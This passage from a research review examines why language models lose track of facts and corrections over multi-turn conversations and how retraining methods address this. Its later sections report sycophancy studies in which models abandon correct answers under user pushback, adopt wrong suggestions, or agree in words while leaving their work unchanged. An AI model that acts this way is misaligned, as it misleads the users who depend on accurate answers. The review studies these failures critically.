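In another group of tasks, the user asks about a distant topic after raising a more recent one. The user discusses how to handle support tickets about refund evidence, later brings up a ticket about resubmitting documents, and then asks "Does it still go that way?", meaning the refund tickets. Models often took "it" to mean the recent ticket, an error that favours the later message over the earlier one. Scores ranged from 78.0% for Grok 4.5 to 20.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

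The scores are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 209 tasks in the full benchmark from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty. They also didn't test what happens when only the position of the cat remark changes, so distance is only one possible cause. Another is that the remark is a hint the model has to interpret. In one pet-safety task, Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and treated lilies as toxic, but recommended other flowers that poison cats.

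Reasoning before answering raised Kimi K2.6's score on the passing remarks from 35.3% to 56.3%, and Hy3's from 36.4% to 55.4%. Ye and colleagues also found that the model's earlier replies helped preserve such remarks, presumably because a reply that mentions the cat repeats the fact closer to the final question. But on tasks where values kept changing, removing those replies reduced the model's own errors.

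### Length by itself

A long conversation puts more text between a fact and the point where the model needs it, and it also contains more guesses, changes and distractions. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from these other factors. They asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either at the start of a conversation or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 earlier turns. The final message always contained the whole question, and the models could answer "I don't know".

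When the earlier turns were only procedural confirmations, all three models gave a higher ratio of right to wrong answers as the conversation grew longer. Most other kinds of earlier turn were neutral or helpful. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when the earlier turns pushed it towards the wrong answer. As those turns accumulated, it became less accurate and less often responded that it did not know.

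Some of the improvement may mean little, because DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model answered only 14% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and any text that helped it understand the task could have raised its score a lot. All three models are also small, and a yes-or-no question is much simpler than a program or a report. Still, the experiment shows that extra turns need not reduce accuracy when the last message is complete.

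Longer contexts seem to hurt mainly because they can hold more competing material. In the interference tests by Guo and colleagues, length did harm mainly when old values were present. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that filler unrelated to the task did little damage in most models.

### What position can explain about ignored corrections

When a model replies right after a user's correction, the correction is in the last message, and most of these experiments found an advantage for information at that end of the context. A position effect should therefore favour the correction over the original request, so position is a poor explanation if the model ignores the correction anyway.

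In Greta's case, other details followed the change, so the 21% was in the middle of the context by the final answer, where a position effect could have worked against it. But the effect was probably small. The 20-passage prompts of 2023 averaged about 3,000 tokens, comparable to a chat of several long turns, and the large models of 2026 lose only two or three points at the worst position in such prompts. That is far less than Claude Sonnet 5 lost in conversation even when the user changed nothing.

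The larger drops among similar math problems suggest that position matters more when the context contains several similar candidates, such as an old and a new percentage. Whatever comes last then has the advantage, and that may not be the correction. The model's latest answer normally comes just before the user's new message, so a recency effect would strengthen a recent wrong answer as well as the correction.

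Position alone does not explain the problem, because GPT-4o still fell short in the recap experiment, where the final message repeated every fact in the most favoured position. To test the effect of position directly on current models, researchers could insert the same correction at the second, fifth or eighth turn of otherwise identical conversations and compare the final answers.

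## Third explanation: models can combine the messages but are not trained to

The third explanation attributes the problem to training, whereas the first two attribute it to the model's old answers or the user's old values in the transcript. On this view, a model can already combine what a user says over several messages, but it has had little practice doing so, and its training has rewarded habits that interfere.

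The single-turn baseline is the main evidence that models can combine the messages. A model that solves a problem when all the facts come in one message can evidently understand those facts and do the arithmetic. The eight-try test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues also suggests that models, at least small ones, can usually still produce the right answer in conversation.

The habits supposedly come from the later stages of training, when developers reward the replies that people prefer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that this often penalises evasive replies, so a model with an incomplete request does best by guessing what a typical user would want and answering that. *Found in Conversation* similarly attributes the habits to training that rewards each reply on its own. Both accounts are plausible, but neither study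 tests them. A test would need two models that differ only in how their training rewarded early answers.

### The intent-mismatch argument

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to miscommunication between the user and the model. People shorten what they mean in different ways, so the same words can express different wishes, and a model trained to suit the average user will misread some users. In the snowball problem, the user moves on to the next fact without objecting to the guess that Jay's sister is helping. The model may take this as agreement, a mistake Liu and colleagues consider common.

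They split the chance of a reply R, given the conversation C, into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The sum runs over every intent I that the user might have. The first factor is how well the model carries out a request it has understood, and the second is how well it works out what the request is. GPT-5.2 solved 91.1% of the tasks when everything came in one message and 48.5% in conversation. If it carried out requests equally well in both settings, and never succeeded after misreading one, it must have understood the request in about 53% of the conversations.

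Liu and colleagues draw the strong conclusion from this that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone. If the user's words leave out part of the request, reasoning cannot recover it from the conversation. A larger model only predicts what the average user wants with more confidence, while filling in the missing part requires a record of how this particular user talks.

That is true of a detail the user never mentions, but in a sharded conversation every necessary fact is in the context by the last turn. Liu and colleagues write later in the paper that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how to apply them. Better training might well correct that kind of failure.

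They also cite Laban and colleagues' results as showing a relative loss of about 60% whatever the model's size. That figure appears to be the share of the score that the models kept rather than lost. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini kept 62% of its single-turn score, GPT-5.2 kept 53% and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept 64%. Even if every model lost the same share, training might still help, because companies train their models in similar ways and could have given them all the same habit.

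The formula has a weak point too, because it assumes that once the model has identified the request, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its answer. In the recap experiment, GPT-4o still fell short when the last message contained every fact, which is evidence against this assumption.

### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that does not depend on the scaling claim. A second model, the mediator, reads the transcript and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant answers that request without seeing the conversation.

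The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model writes after comparing conversations in which the assistant failed with single messages from which it solved the same problems. The researchers used five such pairs for each type of task. The table shows average scores across programming, database queries, tool calls and math, with five runs per problem.

| Model | Everything in one message | Conversation | Conversation with mediator | Share of gap closed |
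|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper lists 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average for a single message, but its scores on the four tasks average 91.1.)

The gains are large, and they extend to a model that reasons at length. But they provide little evidence about differences between users. The rules printed in the paper require the mediator to collect the numbers and details that the user provided, ignore the AI's replies and end with the original question. These rules would suit any user, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users all behave alike.

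A plain list might have worked better than the mediator. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four tasks when it received all the shards as bullet points in one message, 10 points more than with the mediator. The comparison is rough because the mediator had to work from the simulated user's rewordings. Still, it suggests that putting the user's messages together matters more than interpreting them.

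The mediator also removes the assistant's old answers from view, so the first explanation also predicts an improvement. Two methods that mainly summarise or retrieve earlier material helped GPT-4o-mini much less. Summaries raised its score from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and looks them up later, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main problem, which is reasonable because the facts were in the context all along.

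### Would clarifying questions be enough?

If the problem starts with a guess, one remedy is for the model to ask or wait instead. *Found in Conversation* tested four simple ways to get five open models to do this on math problems. One was a system prompt rule against guessing missing values or calculating an answer without them. It raised Phi-4's score from 61.2% to 67.9% and OLMo 2 13B's from 54.4% to 61.3%, but it lowered the scores of the three smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B's, which fell from 44.7% to 31.3%. Letting GPT-4o-mini decide when the model had enough information lowered all five models' scores.

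A model that waits may never answer. Even without special instructions, the five models gave no answer after the last fact in 5% to 22% of conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, these cases made up about two fifths of its failures. Premature answers therefore explain only part of the shortfall, at least in small models.

Training a model to ask for more information does not guarantee better answers either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, CollabLLM, on Llama 3.1 8B. In math conversations, the model solved 43.3% of the problems with this training and 44.3% without it.

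In the conversations about company accounts in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, models learned to ask clarifying questions but usually still gave wrong final answers. In one conversation, a user asks for net sales from cream without saying which year. Before training, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B almost never asked about such gaps. After training, they asked on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous turns, but when they asked, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time.

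The study concludes that models now struggle mainly to use the user's reply. Its figures don't quite establish this, because any clarifying question counted as the correct action. A model that asked about the product when the year was missing got credit for asking, and the simulated user then answered "irrelevant", so some of the wrong final answers must come from wrong questions. The models were also poor at the accounts themselves. On unambiguous turns where they correctly chose to answer without asking, their answers were right only 38% and 36% of the time.

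Asking the right questions is even harder when several facts are missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built puzzles for *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* in which they know exactly which facts would determine the answer. The model asks for one fact per turn and decides when to stop. It succeeds if it collects enough information to determine the answer, even if it then answers incorrectly.

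The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rarely labeled a logic puzzle with missing facts as complete, but they underestimated how many facts were missing. When the puzzle lacked two facts, they gave too low a number more than four times as often as too high a one. When asked to name the facts they needed, no model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time with two missing, or more than 20% with three.

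When one fact was missing, models that asked better questions in the first three turns tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.60). When three facts were missing, that correlation was close to zero (−0.05), but the quality of questions from the fourth turn on still correlated with success (0.46 to 0.48 across the puzzles). The task itself partly explains this, because a model that needs three facts and wastes one of its first three questions can succeed only on a later turn. The correlations also compare whole models, so they do not show that better late questions caused the success.

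Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared conversations in which the first question was useful with conversations in which only the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, success rates on logic puzzles differed by no more than five percentage points between the two cases. If early prompts dominated, the difference should have been larger. But models may recover more easily from a useless question than from a wrong answer, because only the wrong answer puts a false claim in the transcript.

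In medical tasks, the order of the questions also mattered. Models that asked out of order gave fewer correct final answers, even when they eventually obtained every finding. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Models need to ask good questions when the user will not volunteer the facts, but they also have to combine the answers. When different models read the same finished game of Twenty Questions, some identified the object much more often than others.

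### Rewarding replies that match the single-turn answer

Retraining tests the third explanation more directly. If a model can already combine the messages and only lacks practice, retraining should improve it without a stronger model to teach it or any change to its design.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues call their method RLSTA, for reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors. They select conversations where a model tends to fail but does better when the same problem is given in a single message. The model writes eight versions of the last reply, and training makes the better ones more likely.

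A version earns one point for a correct answer. It also earns a smaller reward for resembling what the original model would have written after reading the complete request. To measure this, the original model reads that request, followed by the new reply, and assigns each of the reply's n tokens a probability p. The resemblance is the geometric mean

Rₛ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

and the total reward is

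R = Rᵥ + Rₛ/8

where Rᵥ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would give an Rₛ of 0.6. A reply that brings in an invented fact tends to score low, because nothing in the complete request makes that fact likely.

In one of the paper's examples, John has 12 two-hour sessions of physical therapy at $125 an hour, which cost $3,000 in total. Earlier in the conversation, the model made up an insurance policy that covers 80%. The original model applies this policy and answers $600, while the retrained model, given the same transcript, answers $3,000.

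The table shows the percentage of math problems solved in conversation. "Correctness only" is ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers without the comparison to a single-turn reply.

| Model | Added details: untrained | Correctness only | RLSTA | Corrections: untrained | Correctness only | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
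| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |

Rewarding right answers in conversation produced more than half of each gain on added details. The comparison with single-turn replies added another 4 to 8 points on those tasks, but it changed scores on corrections by at most 2 points and made one model slightly worse. Practice with conversations seems to matter more than the particular reward. The models' single-turn scores hardly changed, so better math skills alone don't explain the gains.

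The training used only 500 or 600 math conversations per model, and some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. In programming conversations, Qwen3 4B's score rose from 37.0% to 55.2%, although the other three models gained 4 to 7 points. Qwen3 4B's score also rose from 57.4% to 85.8% in conversations where users first gave false details one by one and then corrected them all, a combination its training had not included. Another version of the model, trained without extended reasoning, did better even with reasoning turned on.

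RLSTA cannot teach a model to solve problems it fails when they are given in a single message, and it does not teach the model to ask for information the user has not offered.

### Teaching a model with its own complete view

*Found in Conversation* uses the model as its own teacher. In the first stage, the model is trained on conversations in which the right behaviour is to wait for all the facts before answering. Almost all the final answers in these conversations are correct answers that the model itself gave when the same problem was presented in a single message.

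The second stage runs two copies of the model. One copy, the student, has the conversation with the user and writes its own replies, while the other, the teacher, reads all the facts in one message. Both then assign probabilities to each token of the same final answer, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student learns only from this answer, when both copies have the same information.

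The table gives the percentage of sharded math problems that each model solved. The last column is the improvement divided by the original gap between the model's scores in one message and in a conversation.

| Model | One message, untrained | Conversation, untrained | Conversation, trained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
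| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The smallest model's improvement came with a drop in its single-message score, from 60.2% to 52.6%, while the larger models' scores changed by at most 4.4 points. Most conversations also became shorter, by up to a third, because the models replaced long guesses with brief requests for more information.

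Comparing the two stages helps separate the effect of premature answers from other problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised the score from 44.7% to 55.6%, about 40% of the gap. Adding a version of the second stage with ready-made earlier replies raised it to 60.0%, and the full method, in which the student model wrote those replies itself, reached 71.7%. Most of the improvement came after the model had been trained to wait. Part of this later gain may come from correcting the excessive reluctance to answer that the first stage caused.

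Replacing this kind of teacher with a larger model did not work. When Llama 3.1 8B taught Llama 3.2 3B by conventional means, the smaller model's score fell from 39.2% to 30.7%. GPT-4o-mini wrote the requests for more information in the standard training data, but Llama 3.1 8B reached nearly the same score, 70.1%, when it wrote them itself. These results fit the idea that the model mostly needs to learn to use abilities it already has.

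With further training, the trained models also adapted quickly to database queries and tool calls. Each needed 45 to 201 examples from the new task and 0.7 to 6 hours on an A100, an older data-centre chip. Llama 3.1 8B's score on database queries then rose from 31.4% to 62.0%, close to the 65.4% it scored when given the task in a single message.

Some of these gains come from learning the required format. Phi-4's score on tool calls rose from 29.9% to 89.0%, far above its single-message score of 67.3%, because the original model often wrote calls that the checker rejected.

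### Training on accepted and rejected changes

When a user changes a request, the teacher's complete message must reflect the user's decision. Intent-OPSD, the method from the study that included Greta's paycheck, gives the teacher the revised problem if the user accepted a change and the original problem if the user rejected it. The student reads the full conversation and writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

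Chen and colleagues trained four open models, with 7 to 26 billion parameters, on each of their four task types. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model reads the same conversations and learns to reproduce the teacher's correct answers.

| Type of conversation | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.10 | 55.57 | 59.42 |
| Two neutral questions | 42.71 | 51.83 | 55.55 |
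| Change accepted | 40.96 | 43.03 | 50.93 |
| Change rejected | 31.46 | 39.13 | 38.57 |
| Average | 40.31 | 47.39 | 51.12 |

The average gain was 10.81 points, and ordinary fine-tuning achieved about two thirds of it. The gain was smallest where the user rejected a change. Relative to a conversation with no change, a rejected proposal lowered scores by 14.6 points before training and 20.9 after, while an accepted one lowered them by 5.1 before and 8.5 after. Training made the models better at conversations overall but did not make them less sensitive to proposed changes.

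One model, Qwen3-8B, got worse at the task the method was meant to teach. Its accuracy on math problems with a rejected change fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

The training improved tool calls by 21.5 points on average, but programming by only 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that picking the right values is often enough to correct a tool call, whereas a program can still fail for other reasons. They trained each model separately for each type of task, so the results do not show whether the skill transfers between them. The method also requires a record, during training, of which version of the request is in force, which is easy to arrange with scripted users but harder with real transcripts.

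### Training on failed tests

The methods above train a model to combine requirements, while *MURPHY* (2025) trains it to use the results of failed tests on its code. The model writes eight programs for a task. Each one that fails goes back to the model with its test results, and the model writes eight new versions, so one task can produce up to 72 programs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would give a failed program little credit, even if its error message led straight to the solution. *MURPHY* passes credit backwards. If r(v) is the share of tests that program v passes, its adjusted reward is

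r̃(v) = max(r(v), r̃(u₁), r̃(u₂), …)

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the revisions made from it. A program that passes 40% of its tests gets full credit if one of its revisions passes them all.

Three small models trained on 1,000 problems did better than versions trained with other methods when all of them had up to three attempts. The largest improvement over the best alternative was 6.2 percentage points, for OLMo 2 7B on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. That model passed 45.5% of the tasks with one attempt and 52.2% with up to three, so it recovered a net 12% or so of its initial failures. Qwen3 1.7B recovered about 31% of its failures on another set, MBPP. Simply trying again would have fixed some of these failures.

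The reward is as high for a repairable failure as for a correct first answer, which might weaken the incentive to write a correct program on the first attempt. Any such effect was small, since first-attempt scores were mostly about as high as those of the best alternative. Training Qwen3 4B took about 11 hours on eight H100 chips, compared with about 23 hours for ReVeal, another method that teaches the model to check its own code. Discarding the least informative groups of revisions before training on them shortened each training step by about a fifth in tests on the smaller Qwen3 model.

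### Does a successful treatment identify the cause?

These results contradict the claim that better training cannot close the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, two models did as well in conversation after training as they had with a single message, and neither learned anything about individual users' habits.

Higher scores after further training would not prove that a lack of training caused the problem. The design of a transformer might make it favour text it has already written. Training could raise scores by reducing that tendency, just as it could by filling a gap left by earlier training.

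The methods also change several things at once. A model that learns to wait puts fewer guesses into the transcript, which would help if the first explanation is right. RLSTA also affected inertia. After training, the models' final answers still resembled their previous replies when those replies were sound, but less so when they were misleading. The first and third explanations may therefore describe two stages of the same failure, in which training that rewards early answers leads models to guess, and their reluctance to drop those guesses makes their final answers worse. Researchers could learn more by giving a retrained model some transcripts that contain only its own wrong answers and others that contain only the user's outdated values, then checking which kind it handles better than before.

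It is also uncertain whether the gains would last outside simulated conversations. The RLSTA and *Found in Conversation* studies built both their training problems and their tests by splitting complete tasks into pieces, so a model could learn patterns specific to that setup, such as that the missing number always arrives eventually. *Found in Conversation* also ran a small test in which the simulated user stated false values and corrected them later. The retrained Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.5% of 20 problems in this test and 71.0% of the same problems with an ordinary simulated user. That is encouraging, but the user was still a program that supplied every fact and corrected every mistake.

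None of these studies tested a retrained model with real users, and the largest model they retrained has 26 billion parameters. Real users may never supply a missing detail, or may want a rough answer before they decide what else to say. A model that has learned to wait for every number before answering would serve some of them worse than one that guesses, states its assumption and drops that assumption when the user objects.

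## Why models also give way to wrong corrections

Claude Sonnet 5, which kept Greta's car payment at 20% after the user had changed it, gives way easily in other tests. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked it factual questions and had the user support an answer that conflicted with its own. It adopted the user's answer 78% of the time. Half of the users' answers were wrong, so it adopted at least 56% of the wrong ones.

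Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives way to a view because the user holds it, whether or not the view is right. Sycophancy makes ignored corrections harder to explain, because a model that only gave later messages too little weight should ignore bad corrections as well as good ones. If a model misses good corrections and accepts bad ones, it may have trouble telling them apart.

*Are You Sure?* (2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which researchers challenged models' answers on classification tasks. The most effective wording of the challenge lowered accuracy almost three times as much as the least effective. Accuracy also fell nearly eight times as much on a legal task as on one about logical fallacies.

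### Objections to right answers

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference. Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by inventing evidence, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Every model gave way on some answers. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

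Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten changed at the first objection. The models still kept most of their correct answers, since the drop was 31 to 35 points, although Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that every model "gave up on providing correct answers".

Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them. Illingworth tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about false climate claims. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after the user posed as a climate scientist. Nine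 conversations per chatbot are too few to establish a rate, but the differences between the chatbots are a reason not to apply the report's average to any particular model.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tests objections that give no reasons. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old, multiple-choice math questions, then replied "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row. With "Think again", Gemini's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest point. Simply repeating the question nine times changed its accuracy by no more than 2.8%, so the challenge caused most of the drop.

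On a set of very hard questions, however, the same challenges raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from about 10% to about 12%. He and colleagues describe both results with two probabilities. If p is the chance that a challenge turns a right answer wrong, q is the chance that it turns a wrong answer right, and aᵢ is the accuracy at turn i, then

aᵢ₊₁ = (1 − p)aᵢ + q(1 − aᵢ)

and accuracy drifts towards q/(p + q). With p at 0.3 and q at 0.1, it drifts to 25%, whether the model starts at 41% or at 10%. A model that merely guessed again after each challenge would show the same drift without any tendency to agree with the user.

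The long-run forecasts are rough. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but the formula predicts that it would eventually fall to 25.8%.

### A test with right and wrong suggestions

The climate test challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have earned a perfect score. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called stick-or-switch, which also rewards a model for changing its answer when it should.

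The questions come from three clinical datasets: MedQA, based on the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams; and JAMA CC, a set of difficult real cases from medical journals. The 17 models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each open model answered 1,200 questions per dataset, and the two OpenAI models answered 400.

A model first chooses between two options. If it picks the target answer, the next message offers another option and asks whether the model wants to stick or switch. The conversation ends when the model switches or the options run out. It comes in three versions:

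- The target is the right answer, and every later suggestion is wrong.
- The right answer is missing, the target is "None of the Above", and every later suggestion is wrong.
- The model picks "None of the Above" over a wrong option, and the next suggestion is either the right answer or another wrong one.

The last version covers all four things that can happen after a correction. The table shows them for two models on MedQA.

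| | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model switches | Accepts a good correction: GPT-5.2 93.1%, Qwen3 32B 47.7% | Accepts a bad correction: GPT-5.2 4.2%, Qwen3 32B 49.2% |
| Model stays | Ignores a good correction: GPT-5.2 6.9%, Qwen3 32B 52.3% | Resists a bad correction: GPT-5.2 95.8%, Qwen3 32B 50.8% |

If half of the suggestions were right, both models would switch a little under 49% of the time. That rate alone would not show that GPT-5.2 nearly always makes the right choice while Qwen3 32B does no better than chance.

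Suppose a model accepts a share h of right suggestions and a share f of wrong ones, and a share s of all suggestions are right. Its overall switching rate is

sh + (1 − s)f

and it gains more from switching than it loses when

s > f / (h + f)

On MedQA, user corrections improve GPT-5.2's results overall if the user is right more than about 4% of the time. For Qwen3 32B, the user must be right more than half the time. On JAMA CC, the user must be right more than 36% of the time for corrections to improve GPT-4o's results.

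*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies that drew the same distinction. SycEval separates false reversals from helpful corrections. In Belief-R, models that were open to genuine evidence also risked dropping sound conclusions.

### How well the models could tell the difference

The next table gives the percentage of wrong and right suggestions that some of the models accepted after choosing "None of the Above".

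| Model | MedQA, wrong | MedQA, right | JAMA CC, wrong | JAMA CC, right | MedMCQA, wrong | MedMCQA, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 93.1 | 20.1 | 92.9 | 21.4 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 92.0 | 53.0 | 94.4 | 37.0 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5 | 91.8 | 59.7 | 93.4 | 38.9 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 49.8 | 21.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.2 | 47.7 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.7 | 52.8 |
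| Average of all 17 | 36.3 | 65.7 | 47.7 | 70.6 | 42.7 | 67.4 |

Guo, Yan and colleagues define blind switching as accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, and they conclude that most of the models tend towards it. Their figures support this for only five models: the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the two models with 1 billion. The others accepted noticeably more right suggestions than wrong ones. The larger models' main fault was accepting too many of both.

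Even the Qwen3 results may not show sycophancy, because the models seem to have switched answers at random. When the target was the right answer, these three models kept it to the end 12.8% to 13.5% of the time on JAMA CC and MedMCQA, and about 6% of the time on MedQA. Those rates are close to the chances of a coin landing heads three times in a row (one in eight) and four times in a row (one in sixteen). A sycophantic model would switch far more than half the time. Qwen3 models often reason before they answer, so the study's request for direct answers may have disrupted them, or the scoring may have been faulty. Qwen3 4B did not show this pattern.

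On MedQA, the 17 models chose the right answer 57.4% of the time when they saw all the options at once, but kept it through the whole conversation only 41.0% of the time. This average loss of 16.4 points is the study's main figure, but it shrinks to about 7.5 points without the three Qwen3 models. GPT-5.2 lost at most 2.5 points on any dataset.

Models had more trouble sticking with "None of the Above". GPT-5.2 kept a right answer to the end on 76% to 90% of questions, depending on the dataset, but kept "None of the Above" on only 49% to 70%. The paper reports an average loss of 32.4 points on MedQA, but the baseline numbers in its table are identical to the models' accuracy when the right answer was present. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much less often the models said "None of the Above" in conversation.

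### Stubborn models and pliable ones

In linguistics, "repair" is how speakers fix misunderstandings. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, tested repair in language models with 2,511 solvable math problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. After each reply, the user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its particular answer, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" None of the solvable problems had 36 as the answer.

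The table gives the results on solvable problems, with ranges across the three challenges.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B distilled version | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

DeepSeek corrected far more of its mistakes, but it had few to correct. Out of 100 problems it got about 95 right at first, so a challenge would cost it 29 to 41 right answers and repair three or four wrong ones. (An appendix puts its accuracy after the challenges at 37%, which can't be right if it kept at least 56.6% of its right answers.)

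When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o changed fewer than 1% of its right answers and 27% or 28% of its wrong ones, usually to another wrong answer. The question evidently prompted it to check again, but it could seldom find the mistake.

How often Mistral 7B, the fifth model, kept its right answers depended on how the user questioned them. It kept 92.2% when the user repeated the answer and asked whether it was correct, but 63.8% when the user just asked "Are you sure?"

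When the user proposed 36 as the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers on solvable problems but gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times on unsolvable ones. Unsolvable problems have no arithmetic that a model could redo to check the suggestion.

### Is a short answer easier to change?

Answer length may explain why models give way to some corrections and ignore others. A model can easily change a number or a letter, but to correct a program or a long solution it has to rework what it wrote. Tests of pushback mostly use short answers, while many studies of ignored corrections use long ones.

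The evidence does not support this well. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with single numbers and kept nearly all their correct answers. Llama 4 Maverick repeated options it could identify as wrong on questions with only four choices, and Greta's problem takes two lines of arithmetic. A proper test would ask a model for only the answer in one conversation and the full solution to the same problem in another, then send the same correction in both.

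How the correction arrives may matter more than the length of the answer. In pushback tests, the model reads the objection last, and the objection usually concerns the answer just before it. In Greta's case, the model had to look up the new value and carry it forward, which is a different skill from judging a claim.

### Agreeing in words only

A model may also accept a correction politely and leave its work unchanged, as the models in *Feedback Friction* often did. It may also do the reverse and voice an objection but answer anyway. When the models in the repair study wrongly gave a number for an unsolvable problem, they often mentioned in the same reply that something was wrong with the question. The rate ranged from 42.2% for Phi-4 to 69.7% for Claude, although the classifier that detected these remarks was only 75% accurate.

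*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) therefore criticises studies that label a whole reply as either pushing back or agreeing. ChatGPT's replies to Illingworth show how much the choice of label can matter, because a reply can stop calling a claim false without endorsing it.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models give way only out of politeness, in which case the effect should fade when the user can't see the answer. They told two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and the Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 5 either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they told the models that their score depended only on being correct. The user's wrong suggestion shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. These models were therefore not just saying what the user wanted to hear and keeping a different answer for the grader, though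 a habit of agreeing could persist even when the user can't see the answer.

### Confidence and the pull of the model's own answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the same model can both keep an answer too firmly and change it too readily. The researchers had their main model, Gemma 3 12B, choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice from an invented second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The transcript either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

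When the advice contradicted its answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Showing Gemma its own answer made it more likely to keep that answer, much as contextual inertia would predict. In a simple task about even numbers, Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it was not blindly copying.

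Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model has confidence p in its answer and an adviser who is right with probability a disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model's answer is right becomes

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

which is below one half only when a is greater than p. The model should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, yet with its answer hidden, Gemma switched half the time even when it was 77% confident. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, that point came at 92% and 96% confidence. Opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

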